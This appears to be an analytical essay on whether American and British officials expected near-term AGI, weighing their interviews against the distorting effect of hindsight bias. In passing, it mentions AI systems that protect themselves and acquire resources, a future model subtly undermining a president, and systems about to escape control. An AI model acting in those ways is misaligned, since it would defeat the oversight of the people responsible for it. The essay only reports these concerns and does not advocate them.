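Ball told Statecraft that the White House chief of staff's horizon is "like 10 days", and that anything later is impossibly far away. He told Frazier and colleagues that he himself sometimes had 20 minutes, or an hour, to settle a very complicated question. A large country's delegation might be due in three days, and the staff would need a policy by then. He advises anyone joining the White House to arrive with their ideas already formed, because they won't have time to think of new ones.

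When Ball left, the end of Trump's term was more than 1,200 days away, over 120 times the chief of staff's horizon. A person in that job could sincerely believe that AGI would arrive by then and still never hold a meeting about it. Ball says that things get done in government because of a "forcing function", such as a deadline in an executive order or a speech for which a programme has to be ready. The arrival of AGI can't be scheduled, so it doesn't create that kind of deadline.

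His remark, though, is only about the chief of staff's job, which is to deal with whatever is about to happen to the president. Other offices exist partly to look further ahead. Still, the short horizon explains how a White House could fail to prepare for AGI whatever its staff believed, so a lack of preparation is weaker evidence of their beliefs than it would be in a calmer place.

Labenz asked Ball whether officials built explicit timelines into their planning, for example by giving a 25% chance to Dario Amodei being right about mass unemployment beginning by 2027 and keeping a contingency plan for it. Ball answered that they were certain of one timeline, the end of the president's term on 20 January 2029, which happened to line up with many AI forecasts. When officials worked on electricity for data centres, for instance, the default target was between 2028 and 2030.

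Ball admitted that he didn't know what timelines people would have used without this coincidence. It makes a 2028 deadline weak evidence that officials took near-term AGI seriously, because an official might want new power stations by then either to prepare for AGI or so that the president can open them. Ball described no contingency plan for mass unemployment. He said the administration put workers first but didn't know how bad the disruption would be, and that proposals to share AI's gains through a shorter working week had no traction.

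### Whether he wrote the plan with AGI in mind

When Ball was asked on his last day for the plan's thesis, he said that American institutions could adapt by taking sensible steps now: "We don't have to think pie in the sky about the future". He told Labenz that the plan did not offer a long-term answer to any of the pressing questions about AI, because the government couldn't answer them and shouldn't pretend to. He told Statecraft that the president's objective was simply "American AI dominance".

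The plan has more than 90 recommendations, and Ball wanted departments to be able to carry them out with their existing money and legal powers. That constraint alone would have excluded most measures that make sense only if AGI is close. A new power to halt a dangerous training run, for example, would probably need an act of Congress.

Some of what Ball did include in the plan would be useful if AGI were close. The plan asks intelligence agencies to monitor what China's leading AI companies can do, and it supports research into how AI models work internally and how to control them. When discussing Trump's order against "woke" AI, Ball also imagined a much more capable model, several generations ahead, undermining a president in ways too subtle for anyone to notice. He thinks conservatives who start by worrying about political bias soon arrive at the questions that AI safety researchers have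 been asking for years.

Ball also said that everything he cared deeply about and pushed for made it into the plan, so he probably didn't fight for a section on AGI and lose. Although he expected very powerful AI by 2030, he seems to have chosen to write a plan that colleagues who expected a fizzle could also support, much like Buchanan's approach of "robustly good" measures.

Ball drew a sharper contrast with Biden's team in a March 2026 interview with The Ringer. He said they had seen AI as a race towards "some big model, after which everything is different", with "a Manhattan Project kind of vibe", and pointed to their interest in giant data centres on federal land. Trump's people, he said, cared more about getting AI into use throughout the economy. His account is testimony from a political opponent that the Biden White House took something like AGI seriously.

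I doubt Ball's account of the Biden White House is worth much. He didn't work there, and Biden's 2024 memorandum was largely about getting agencies to use AI, which Ball says interested Biden's officials less. He was also explaining what made his own plan different. But he had come on the programme to condemn the Pentagon for labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after contract talks broke down, so he wasn't simply defending his old employer.

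### What Sacks said in office

Sacks had a grander title than Ball but spent less of his week on the job. When Trump chose him in December 2024, Nover noted in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* that he would not be full-time. He was a special government employee, a category limited to 130 days of service, and he spread those days over more than a year, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. He also stayed at his investment firm.

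Sacks's clearest statement about AGI is a post from August 2025, the month Ball left. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote. He said they had predicted a rapid take-off in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He said the opposite was happening, with the best models scoring about the same on tests, companies repeatedly overtaking each other, and models developing different strengths instead of one becoming good at everything.

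These are sensible reasons to doubt that one company was pulling far ahead in 2025, but much weaker reasons to doubt AGI by 2029. Five companies could all reach it within a few months of each other, and close competition might even get them there sooner. Most people who worry about a take-off also expect it to begin once AI can do most AI research. *AI 2027* predicted this would happen after August 2025, so its forecast is consistent with all of Sacks's observations.

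Sacks presented his assessment as provisional. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the situation was Goldilocks "right now". He also did not deny that AI was improving quickly.

Over the following months he talked less about what AI would do and more about the people who feared it. In November 2025 he blamed hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). By January he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the race with China (Fortune, 2026).

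### What he has said since

Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that Sacks was becoming co-chair of the president's council of outside science and technology advisers, a post he shares with Michael Kratsios, Ball's former boss. Sacks counts as a former official because he no longer runs AI policy, but he still advises the president, so he wasn't free to say anything he liked in his later remarks.

David Sacks's statements since leaving the White House closely resemble his earlier ones. In June he put America's lead over China at six to nine months and said the country could lose it through overregulation. Moriarty (2026) covered the appearance in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. In August he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. In *David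 Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules.

ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that in mid-September Trump called the risks of AI a hoax and efforts to limit it a "SICK conspiracy", and said that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Sacks took the same side on 16 September. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off new calls for AI reform.

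Sacks had been making the central claim since the previous November, that interested parties were paying for the alarm. Despite the timing, he wasn't just repeating the president out of loyalty, and there is no sign that leaving the job changed his mind.

His claim is also about people's motives, which are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Even if somebody did stage Coxon's resignation, AGI might still be two years away, or twenty. Sacks's evidence about the technology itself mostly dates from August 2025, and the models he described then are now well out of date.

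### Others who left

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped shape the action plan, left at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). He gave no reason, saying only that he wanted to help "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" on AI (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post*). Chris Fall, who ran the federal centre that tests AI models, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

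Ball left because his wife was expecting their first child, he thought other people would be better at carrying out the plan, and he missed having strangers on the internet tell him he was wrong. His case suggests caution about inferring from such departures that an adviser had seen something alarming or had decided the whole subject was overblown.

### Whether insiders have seen more

Ball casts some doubt on one reason to trust former officials about AGI, which is that they have seen things the public hasn't. When Labenz asked him what was in the secret briefings from AI companies, Ball said that companies did share private information but never came in to present "our AGI road map", because they knew that government employees leak.

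Ball felt that in some ways he had known more about the companies before he joined the White House, when he could ask friends among their researchers. Once he had a government email address, the researchers became nervous and brought policy staff, who came with a script. At one briefing, he kept asking a well-known researcher technical questions, and the policy staff looked uneasy whenever the answers went into detail. He wasn't certain he had known more from outside, but he told Labenz that working at the White House hadn't left him knowing far more about the companies than Labenz did.

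Officials do learn some secrets. When Labenz asked which developments might upset everyone's expectations, giving a leap in chipmaking as an example, Ball declined to answer because part of what he knew came from material he thought should stay private. The material may concern chips and have nothing to do with AGI, but it shows that his access had some value.

Sacks and Buchanan both led on AI in the White House and could talk to the same companies. Buchanan left thinking AGI was likely by the end of Trump's term, but Sacks said, while still in the job, that the doomers had been wrong.

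The disagreement between Sacks and Buchanan should lower our confidence that insiders know the answer, but it is far from proof that they don't. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose the companies' private evidence were so clear that 90% of officials who saw it would reach the same conclusion. Two officials would then disagree only 18% of the time. If the evidence changed nobody's mind and officials were evenly split to begin with, two of them would disagree half the time, almost three times as often.

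Even that is probably too strong, because presidents don't choose their advisers at random. Trump was never likely to give the job to someone who thought like Buchanan. Ball says the personnel office asked candidates to predict what position the president would take on an issue, even one he had never discussed with them. With that kind of selection, two White Houses could easily end up with opposite views however clear the evidence was.

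Sacks had also seen seven more months of new models when he wrote his post, because Buchanan's access ended in January 2025, just as Sacks's began. This explains little, though, because Buchanan was following the same public releases, and late in 2025 he still saw no sign of progress slowing.

They also seem to have formed their views before they had access. Buchanan published his argument about computing power in 2020. Ball did most of his research for the action plan before he joined the White House, and said that nothing he had seen had changed his forecast. Anyone could check Sacks's three reasons by comparing the models on sale. None of these men has said that a secret briefing changed his mind about when AGI would arrive.

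Sacks and Buchanan may disagree less than they appear to. Buchanan was talking about a system that can do almost any cognitive task, and Sacks about one company's model pulling rapidly ahead of all the others. If five companies have AGI in January 2029, both men will have been right. Ball, who worked in Trump's White House, gives a window of 2027 to 2030, which includes Buchanan's deadline, though he declines to call the technology AGI. The clearer disagreement is over what to do about AGI and whether the people raising the alarm are sincere. To find out whether Sacks and Buchanan differ about timing, an interviewer would have to ask both the same concrete question, such as whether an AI system will be able to do all of an accountancy firm's work by January 2029.

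## What former officials in Britain and elsewhere describe

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned about AI in London as well as Washington. Several British officials who dealt with them have since left government and talked about it. They say much more about how they came to worry about AI than about when they expected AGI.

### Downing Street before ChatGPT

Dominic Cummings, who ran the campaign for Brexit, was chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson from July 2019 to November 2020, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He was thinking about AGI before he took the post. His blog post *On the referendum #31* has "nuclear/AGI safety" in its title and opens with a warning that intelligent systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless somebody counters those drives. On his first day in the prime minister's office, he wore a T-shirt with the logo of OpenAI,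 then a little-known company, according to Dunn (2026) in *The silent coup*, an investigation of AI in British politics.

There is less reason to think Cummings expected AGI soon. The Spectator's *‘I’m plagued by worries of disaster’* (2021), an interview from nine months after he left, describes him worrying about whether AI will dominate mankind by 2050. The date appears in the interviewer's paraphrase, just before a joke about asteroids, so it may not be exactly what Cummings said. Still, the interviewer probably would not have written 2050 if Cummings had talked about 2025.

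Cummings describes a Downing Street that could barely plan. In *Dominic Cummings*, a podcast interview, he told Patel that the prime minister's time went on the media and one crisis after another, while nobody in the background kept working on the most important problems. When he arrived, there wasn't even a system that let three people edit the same press release. In *Q&A*, a page on his site, he adds that political leaders have practically no understanding of the "scaling hypothesis", the idea behind the scaling laws that had persuaded Buchanan.

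So Cummings had heard that AGI might be dangerous and took the danger seriously, apparently for decades. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Johnson or his cabinet did even that much.

James Phillips, a neuroscientist who answered Cummings's call for "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street, was a special adviser from April 2020 to September 2022, according to Research Professional News' *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury ‘meddling’*. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) makes the stronger claim that his team often spoke to AI researchers, who believed they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public. He defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human intelligence, and says some of the researchers were frightened by what they were making.

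Phillips left about two months before ChatGPT came out. If he remembers these conversations correctly, people working for the prime minister had heard that superintelligence was close before most of the public had used a capable chatbot. His team "grew increasingly concerned", which suggests they thought the researchers might be right.

Phillips doesn't say what date the researchers gave, and "much closer" could mean 2035 if the public discussion was about 2060. The forecasts he quotes are from 2023. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected some form of human-equivalent intelligence within a decade, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected superintelligence by 2030 or 2031. Phillips calls this the short term, but Altman's date was about seven years away when he wrote.

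He also wrote the article a week before the Bletchley summit to argue for regulating AI, so he had reason to pick out the most alarming conversations. He remembers giving other people less dramatic warnings at the time. He told Dunn that when he warned a group of MPs in 2021 that somebody else's politics could be built into AI models, they asked him, "What's AI?"

In Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, a 2024 interview that lasts almost an hour, Phillips never brings up AGI. He talks about COVID tests and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he helped create to fund risky research. He mentions DeepMind several times, but as a good model for a research institute. The interviewer didn't ask him about AGI, so his silence doesn't contradict the article. It does suggest that AGI was a small part of his job, which he says the pandemic dominated for at least the first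 year.

Phillips's and Cummings's accounts are a little hard to reconcile. If researchers were telling Phillips's team that superintelligence was much closer than people realised, it is odd that Cummings, who had hired him, was worrying about 2050 in August 2021. The most alarming conversations may have come after Cummings left, or the interviewer may have got the date wrong.

### How Rishi Sunak came to hold a summit

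Rishi Sunak became prime minister in the autumn of 2022, about a month before ChatGPT was released. In 2023 his government set up a £100 million AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. That November it held a summit of governments and companies at Bletchley Park.

By Dunn's account, the persuasion began with Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked with Cummings at the education department and on the Brexit campaign, and had also worked with Altman in Silicon Valley. When de Zoete arrived in Downing Street, he told Simon Case, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or how dangerous they might be. De Zoete arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023, Altman met Sunak and played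 him a convincing fake of his own voice.

Dunn says de Zoete arrived in 2022. If that is right, and he went to Case soon afterwards, the companies were privately warning the White House well before the publicly reported meeting with Kamala Harris in May 2023. But the warning was about not understanding the models, which isn't a forecast of AGI.

Sunak himself remembers a different turning point. He told Smith, the president of Microsoft and host of the May 2026 podcast *AI's Mythos Moment*, that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to see him together in the Cabinet Room. They said that AI was improving so quickly that it had surprised even them, and that it would bring new risks that political leaders had to prepare for. He remembers being told that "your time in office is going to have to deal with them". He thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day that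 they needed to do something.

Sunak places his push for the summit in "early '23", but Perrigo (2025), in *Ground zero for AI safety*, dates the meeting to May. Sunak also recalls telling officials that they had six months to organise the summit, which fits May much better because the summit was in early November. He may have confused the Cabinet Room meeting with Altman's earlier visit. That would be an ordinary mistake after three years, but it matters a little because he describes a single conversation that changed his mind, when he had already heard from one of the three men and probably from de Zoete.

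It also isn't clear that the meeting led to the taskforce. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Sunak on AI, helped design it in the spring of 2023, according to Time, so the work had probably begun by the time the three company heads arrived. Phillips writes that concern about the speed of progress prompted it, and that the government hoped it would work out what to do about "the looming prospect of superintelligence". He had left Downing Street several months earlier, so he must have heard this from others or inferred it.

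According to Sunak, nobody in the Cabinet Room gave a date for AGI. But the company heads described a risk he would have to deal with in office, and he could stay in office only until early 2025 without winning another election, so they can't have meant only a distant superintelligence. He says the most important agreement at Bletchley was that governments would learn to test AI models themselves and that companies would let them do so before release. The tests would check whether models could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear weapons.

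This was a commitment, the last of the four degrees of taking AGI seriously, because Sunak put money, staff and his own reputation into it. But like Biden's demand for safety-test results, it was a response to dangerous AI, and Sunak doesn't say he expected AGI. He also decided against any new law on AI. Phillips wanted much more, including limits on the computing power used to train models and "kill switches" for systems that seemed about to escape.

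Sunak told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that a prime minister can drive only a handful of personal priorities through the system and that AI should be one of the top three. "I wish I had done more on it," he said, and he wished he had spoken to the country more about the coming change. The admission is believable because it doesn't flatter him, and it implies that AI wasn't near the top of his list. Even now, he says that Britain should try to win the race for "everyday AI", meaning the widespread use of models that other countries build, and Horowitz would probably agree.

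#### Two years, or not

In 2023, newspapers quoted Clifford as saying in a television interview that AI could kill many humans within two years, which seemed to be the most alarming British forecast. He said afterwards that the headlines did not reflect his views, the engineering body IET reported. In the interview, he called even the short-term risks "pretty scary", but his examples were things people could already do with AI, such as creating recipes for biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks. The interview therefore isn't evidence that Sunak's advisers expected AGI by 2025.

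Clifford was still in government at that point, and also when he told Time that governments had ways of communicating with each other but had none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023. He stepped down as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of July 2025. In The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), he praises the government's plan for AI and complains about the price of electricity, but doesn't say when he expects AGI.

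#### Who objected

Smith asked Sunak whether he had met any big resistance to the summit. Sunak said he hadn't. The companies were all very keen, he said, and the only doubts came from British officials who were nervous about organising it in six months.

A former official whom Dunn doesn't name remembers it differently, saying that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that all the talk of safety was "putting people off AI". Sunak may never have heard about this, or he may have forgotten it.

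Officials also disagreed about whether AI was special. Staff at the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's websites, didn't see why AI needed its own minister and compared the job to being minister for email. One former official told Dunn that the government's first worry had been a "Terminator 2 scenario" in which chatbots run amok and launch nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, shared that worry but was more concerned about persuasion. According to someone present, he reminded a minister that Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do.

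All of this happened at about the same time. The people who took superintelligence seriously were close to the prime minister, while officials a few streets away thought of AI as another piece of office software.

### Whether the belief outlasted them

In Britain, as in Washington, a few advisers with firm views and direct access to the person in charge had a lot of influence. The British advisers were also connected through Cummings, who had recruited Phillips and worked with de Zoete for years. But Phillips left in September 2022 and de Zoete arrived around then or later, so they were not a team like Buchanan's five.

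A former adviser at the science and technology department told Dunn that staff weren't allowed to use the AI tools they were writing policy for. Senior officials feared that embarrassing questions to the government's chatbot might show up on a screen in Downing Street.

The arrangements Sunak's advisers made have lasted better than Buchanan's. After Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the 2024 election, it kept some of Sunak's AI team and gave the institute more money. Clifford advised both prime ministers. His successor, Jade Leung, had worked on governance at OpenAI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She was appointed partly to prepare for "transformative AI", according to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*.

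It is less clear that ministers still worried about superintelligence. In November 2024, Hassabis spoke to Starmer's cabinet. He had briefed Sunak the year before on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but this time he described how it could make the economy grow and take over paperwork from civil servants. Case, who was in the room, told Dunn that ministers had spent a couple of months finding out how difficult their jobs were and reacted with "real enthusiasm". He said they saw AI as "the way out of this problem", meaning a shortage of money.

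The Spectator reports that Peter Kyle, Starmer's secretary of state for science and technology until 2025, predicted AGI before the 2029 election. It describes AGI as AI that outstrips humans in every area. That definition is stricter than the usual one, and the forecast is firmer than anything in Sunak's account. But at a cabinet away-day in July 2025, two of Kyle's colleagues grumbled about having a session on AI at all.

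Harry Law, a former DeepMind researcher, argued that a government that really believed AGI would arrive before the end of the decade "would be treating it like a national emergency". Britain wasn't doing so. In February 2026, its £500 million fund for British AI companies had not yet invested any money. Law's argument works well against the idea that the whole government was convinced, but less well against the idea that individual ministers were. Kyle could have sincerely believed AGI was near and still been unable to get a data centre connected to the grid when the energy secretary wanted the connection for a wind farm.

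The British accounts also add less to the American ones than their number suggests. Altman and Amodei spoke to both governments, and de Zoete used a White House briefing to argue for one in London. If the two governments came to similar conclusions in 2023, it was most likely because they had listened to the same people.

### Other governments

The record for other governments is much thinner. Sunak mentions that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported the summit from the beginning. He also criticises the European Union for passing several hundred pages of regulation on a technology that nobody yet understood. This is a British politician's view of Brussels, and legislators could have had reasons to pass a long AI law without ever thinking about AGI. Former officials in Brussels, Paris or Ottawa might describe their governments' thinking very differently.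 Without their testimony, there is no good reason to assume that those governments shared London's worries or that they ignored them.

China is the most important gap in these accounts. Sunak says he struggled to decide whether to invite the Chinese government to Bletchley and discussed it with Biden, Sullivan and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state. He invited it partly because he thought any Chinese leader would worry about the same risks. China attended some sessions and signed the same declaration as the United States. ChinaTalk advertised an interview with Clifford as covering "surprising commonalities" in Chinese views of AI safety.

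These are the impressions of British hosts, and the declaration was a diplomatic text that both superpowers could accept. Neither shows whether anyone senior in Beijing expected AGI within five years. The lack of candid interviews with former Chinese officials is also little evidence either way. Whether the leadership had spent 2023 preparing for AGI or had never discussed it, a retired adviser to Xi Jinping would be very unlikely to go on a podcast and say so.

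## How hindsight changes what officials remember

Most of what former officials say about 2021 and 2022 comes from interviews they gave in 2025 or later, when they already knew about ChatGPT and the much stronger systems that followed it. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it more than they did, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes three forms, which can occur together or separately: people misremember what they predicted, come to think the event was always likely, or overrate their own ability to predict. The first matters most for testimony, because a listener usually can't check what an official predicted at the time.

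### How an old doubt disappears

Suppose that in May 2023 Ellen Marsh, the invented deputy national security adviser, thinks there is a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 AI systems will be able to work on their own for days. She doesn't write the figure down. Over the next three years AI systems gain this ability, and she reads a lot about why, so the reasons come to mind easily. She also had reasons for doubt in 2023, such as a chatbot that lost track of a simple task after ten minutes. Those reasons don't help explain what happened, so she seldom thinks about them.

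In December 2026, a podcast host asks a former official what she expected back then. She can't recall a number, so she tries to work it out from what she knows now. She allows for having known less, but not nearly enough. "I'd have said about fifty-fifty," she replies, which is an honest answer but 30 percentage points away from what she thought at the time.

### The Nixon experiment

Marsh's mistake fits an explanation that *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives for the results of an experiment on Israeli students. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran the experiment around President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow, and a journal published it in 1975. According to *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016), this experiment and another by Fischhoff launched the scientific study of hindsight bias.

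Before each trip, the students estimated the probability of each of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. Nobody told them there would be a second test.

After the trip, 119 of the students filled in the same questionnaire again, with the outcomes in a different order. They were asked to repeat their original probabilities or, if they had forgotten one, to give the probability they would have given on the eve of the trip. After that, they reported which events they thought had happened.

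About two-thirds of the students erred mainly towards what happened. If their memories had simply been poor, about half would have. The bias was stronger for events they believed had happened, where the figure was about three-quarters. For events they believed had not happened, it was 57%, which could easily be due to chance.

The bias seemed to grow with time. For events the students believed had happened, 67% showed it when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart, and 84% when they were several months apart. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the students came from different classes. Still, officials talking in 2025 about 2022 are looking back much further than the students were.

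The line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their results implies that a student who had given an event a 30% chance, and then believed it had happened, would remember having given it about 65%. Few of the events that students had thought this unlikely took place, so the figure rests on little data.

Another group of students had made no forecasts and had to say afterwards what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned towards the known outcomes about as often as those of the students who had made forecasts, so making a forecast seems to have given little protection against hindsight.

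### How big the effect is

Later research suggests the average effect is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations.

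If people's estimates of an event have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.39 would move the average by about 8 points, so someone who had said 40% would remember saying 48%. Marsh's 30 points is well above this average, but consistent with the Nixon results for unlikely events that happened.

A shift of 8 points could make an official who had thought AGI possible remember thinking it quite possible, but it would hardly make someone who had dismissed the idea remember predicting it. The research is also mostly about people's memory of how likely they thought something was, so it gives little reason to doubt that Sullivan held a Situation Room exercise on an AI race, and more reason to doubt his memory of how prominent AGI was in it.

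Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that hindsight bias depended on how familiar people were with the task, and that quiz-style questions about facts could make it unusually large. They thought the main cause was probably the way people think rather than a wish to look good. If so, the bias would affect even officials with no reputation to protect.

Students guessing about somebody else's diplomacy are not much like national security advisers, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same pattern when he spent years comparing political experts' forecasts with events. *Everybody's an Expert*, Louis Menand's *New Yorker* review of Tetlock's book, reports that experts routinely claimed to have predicted what happened with more certainty than the record showed. Some became defensive when Tetlock's researchers pointed this out.

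Tetlock found that experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, were less prone to hindsight bias than hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. In *Expert Political judgment*, his notes on Tetlock's book, Jason Collins adds that foxes also learned more from surprises, changing their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Buchanan's conviction about computing power looks like a hedgehog's idea, and Sullivan's habit of collecting opposing views looks more like a fox's, so Buchanan's memory may be at greater risk. That is only a guess from their interviews, though, and Buchanan left a better written record.

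People who work in intelligence may be particularly bad at remembering that something surprised them. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applied the Nixon experiment to its own profession and observed that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events.

### What Buchanan had said before

When Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that many of his hypotheses from 2021 "have come true", he meant those about computing power and national security, not the arrival of AGI. It is reasonable for him to be more confident in them now than he was in 2021. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate the point with an urn containing an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red balls and two blue ones, putting each back, and then draws another blue. Before the fifth draw, the best estimate of the chance of blue is 50%. Afterwards, it is reasonable to think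 the chance was somewhat higher all along, but it would be a mistake to remember having said so before the draw.

Buchanan seems to have avoided that mistake. He told ChinaTalk that he couldn't have proved his hypotheses to anyone in 2021. He also said that when he began exploring AI in 2014 and 2015, he found it intriguing but did not know exactly where it was heading.

Buchanan's earlier writing supports his memory of becoming convinced between 2018 and 2020. *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (Buchanan and Miller, 2017) credits AI's successes to algorithms, powerful computers and data together. It has a section on the importance of data but none on computing power, and it urges governments to encourage the sharing of useful data. By his 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, Buchanan's emphasis had moved from data to computing power.

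*The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which Majalla reprinted from *Foreign Affairs*, shows how much of the later policy he already had in mind. He cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used to train the top AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. He noted that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, and he suggested restricting sales of chips or of the machines that make them.

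The article doesn't mention AGI or give a date for anything like it. Buchanan was impressed that GPT-3 could unscramble anagrams, answer trivia questions and write passable stories, but he didn't predict what its successors would do.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his view of the chip controls was "always maximalist", but his 2020 article was more cautious. In it he advised policymakers to consider restrictions, warned that these might have diminishing returns, and said that shutting out Western technology could help China build its own industry in the long run. He may have become a maximalist by 2021, or he may have toned down his views for a foreign policy magazine. Hindsight bias could also explain the difference. The policy went ahead and he thinks it was right, so he may have forgotten his earlier reservations.

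He named only successes, so it is also hard to know how many of his 2021 hypotheses turned out to be wrong. One cause of hindsight bias that Roese and Vohs list is selective recall, in which people remember mainly the information that fits what they now know.

#### What he said in office

In June 2024, Buchanan told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that the pace of change was both the most exciting and the scariest thing about AI. When the host asked about people who say AI will end the world, Buchanan replied that the companies were all developing AI and that the government had to make sure they did so safely. Neither mentioned AGI.

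He also volunteered that a year or so earlier he would have thought it "basically impossible" to understand the inner workings of AI systems, and that recent research had made him much more hopeful. It is reassuring that he remembered a judgement that now looked too gloomy, although he was looking back only about a year.

Buchanan came closer to the subject on 9 December 2024, in an interview published as CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Gregory Allen of the think tank brought up AGI. Buchanan talked about general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion" and gave no date. Allen then asked whether Buchanan had foreseen larger and more general models when the administration restricted chip sales in 2022. Buchanan said he had been convinced of the importance of computing power since before he joined the government. He cited the *Foreign Affairs* article and declined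 to say what his colleagues had been thinking.

He gave ChinaTalk much the same account a year later. This consistency doesn't confirm what he thought in 2022, because he talked to Allen two years after ChatGPT's release and was describing a memory then too. A statement made in office is good evidence of what the official thought when making it, but if it is about something two years earlier, hindsight can distort it as it can any other recollection.

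People can also remember their own retelling of something instead of the original. Buchanan may have done this in 2025, when he quoted the 2024 memorandum's line about a "paradigm shift" in AI to ChinaTalk and got only half of it right. He had given Allen almost the same wrong version less than seven weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, and had called it a direct quote. In 2025 he was probably remembering his own paraphrase, so the half he got right is weak evidence of how good his memory is.

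Twelve weeks after the interview with Allen, the *New York Times* published his forecast that AGI was likely. He probably held that view already and didn't think a White House adviser should announce it, especially with a new administration about to take over, though he could have formed it after the interview. Officials' public statements can understate what they believe, so a statement that gives no date is weak evidence that the official had none in mind.

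### What Sullivan had said before

In his October 2024 speech, Sullivan said that the government had to prepare for wherever AI might be "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". He called the uncertainty about its development unprecedented. He didn't use the term AGI, and he didn't say whether he agreed with the experts who expected exponential growth or those who expected a plateau.

The planning assumption he described to Labenz ten months later gave more weight to rapid progress than the speech did. New models had come out in the meantime, so he may have changed his mind. The difference would be hindsight bias only if he believed he had always put it that way.

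The speech also helps to date any change in how he explained the chip controls. In 2026 he told The Verge that they were meant to keep China from training frontier models, but he had already described the restricted chips in October 2024 as the ones needed to train and use frontier AI systems. If his explanation changed, much of the change happened while he was still national security adviser, within about two years of the first rules.

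He also said that officials had held long conversations in the Situation Room over the previous year about how AI should spread around the world, including which advanced chips the United States should export. He didn't mention the exercise that he later dated to 2022. That omission is only weak evidence against it, because he would hardly have revealed a secret exercise in a public speech. But his remarks do show that there were later meetings on AI in the same room that he could have confused with it. Sunak seems to have misdated a meeting by a few months after only three years.

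Sullivan's interview with Axios, three days before he left office, contains no date for AGI either. He told the reporters he was "not an AI doomer". The dangers he listed in his own words were the spread of lethal weapons, the loss of jobs and "an avalanche of misinformation", none of which requires AGI.

The article is more dramatic than its quotations from Sullivan. The reporters, not Sullivan, supplied the phrase about "potentially God-like powers", and in a passage meant to summarize his views, they described a technology that many people think will be smarter than humans. Someone reading the article in 2026 could easily conclude that Sullivan had predicted superintelligence, and he could make the same mistake if he used it to refresh his memory.

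Axios also reports his warning that AI progress routinely exceeded projections. So in January 2025 he still remembered AI developing faster than people, perhaps including him, had forecast. An official influenced by hindsight would be more likely to say that it had gone about as expected.

### The statements in order

| Date | Speaker | What he said | Date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020, before office | Buchanan, in the article reprinted by Majalla | Policymakers neglect computing power and should consider restricting chips or chipmaking machines | None |
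| June 2024, in office | Buchanan, to Washington AI Network | The pace of change is both exciting and scary | None |
| October 2024, in office | Sullivan, in his speech | Experts disagree, and the government must prepare for the whole range | None |
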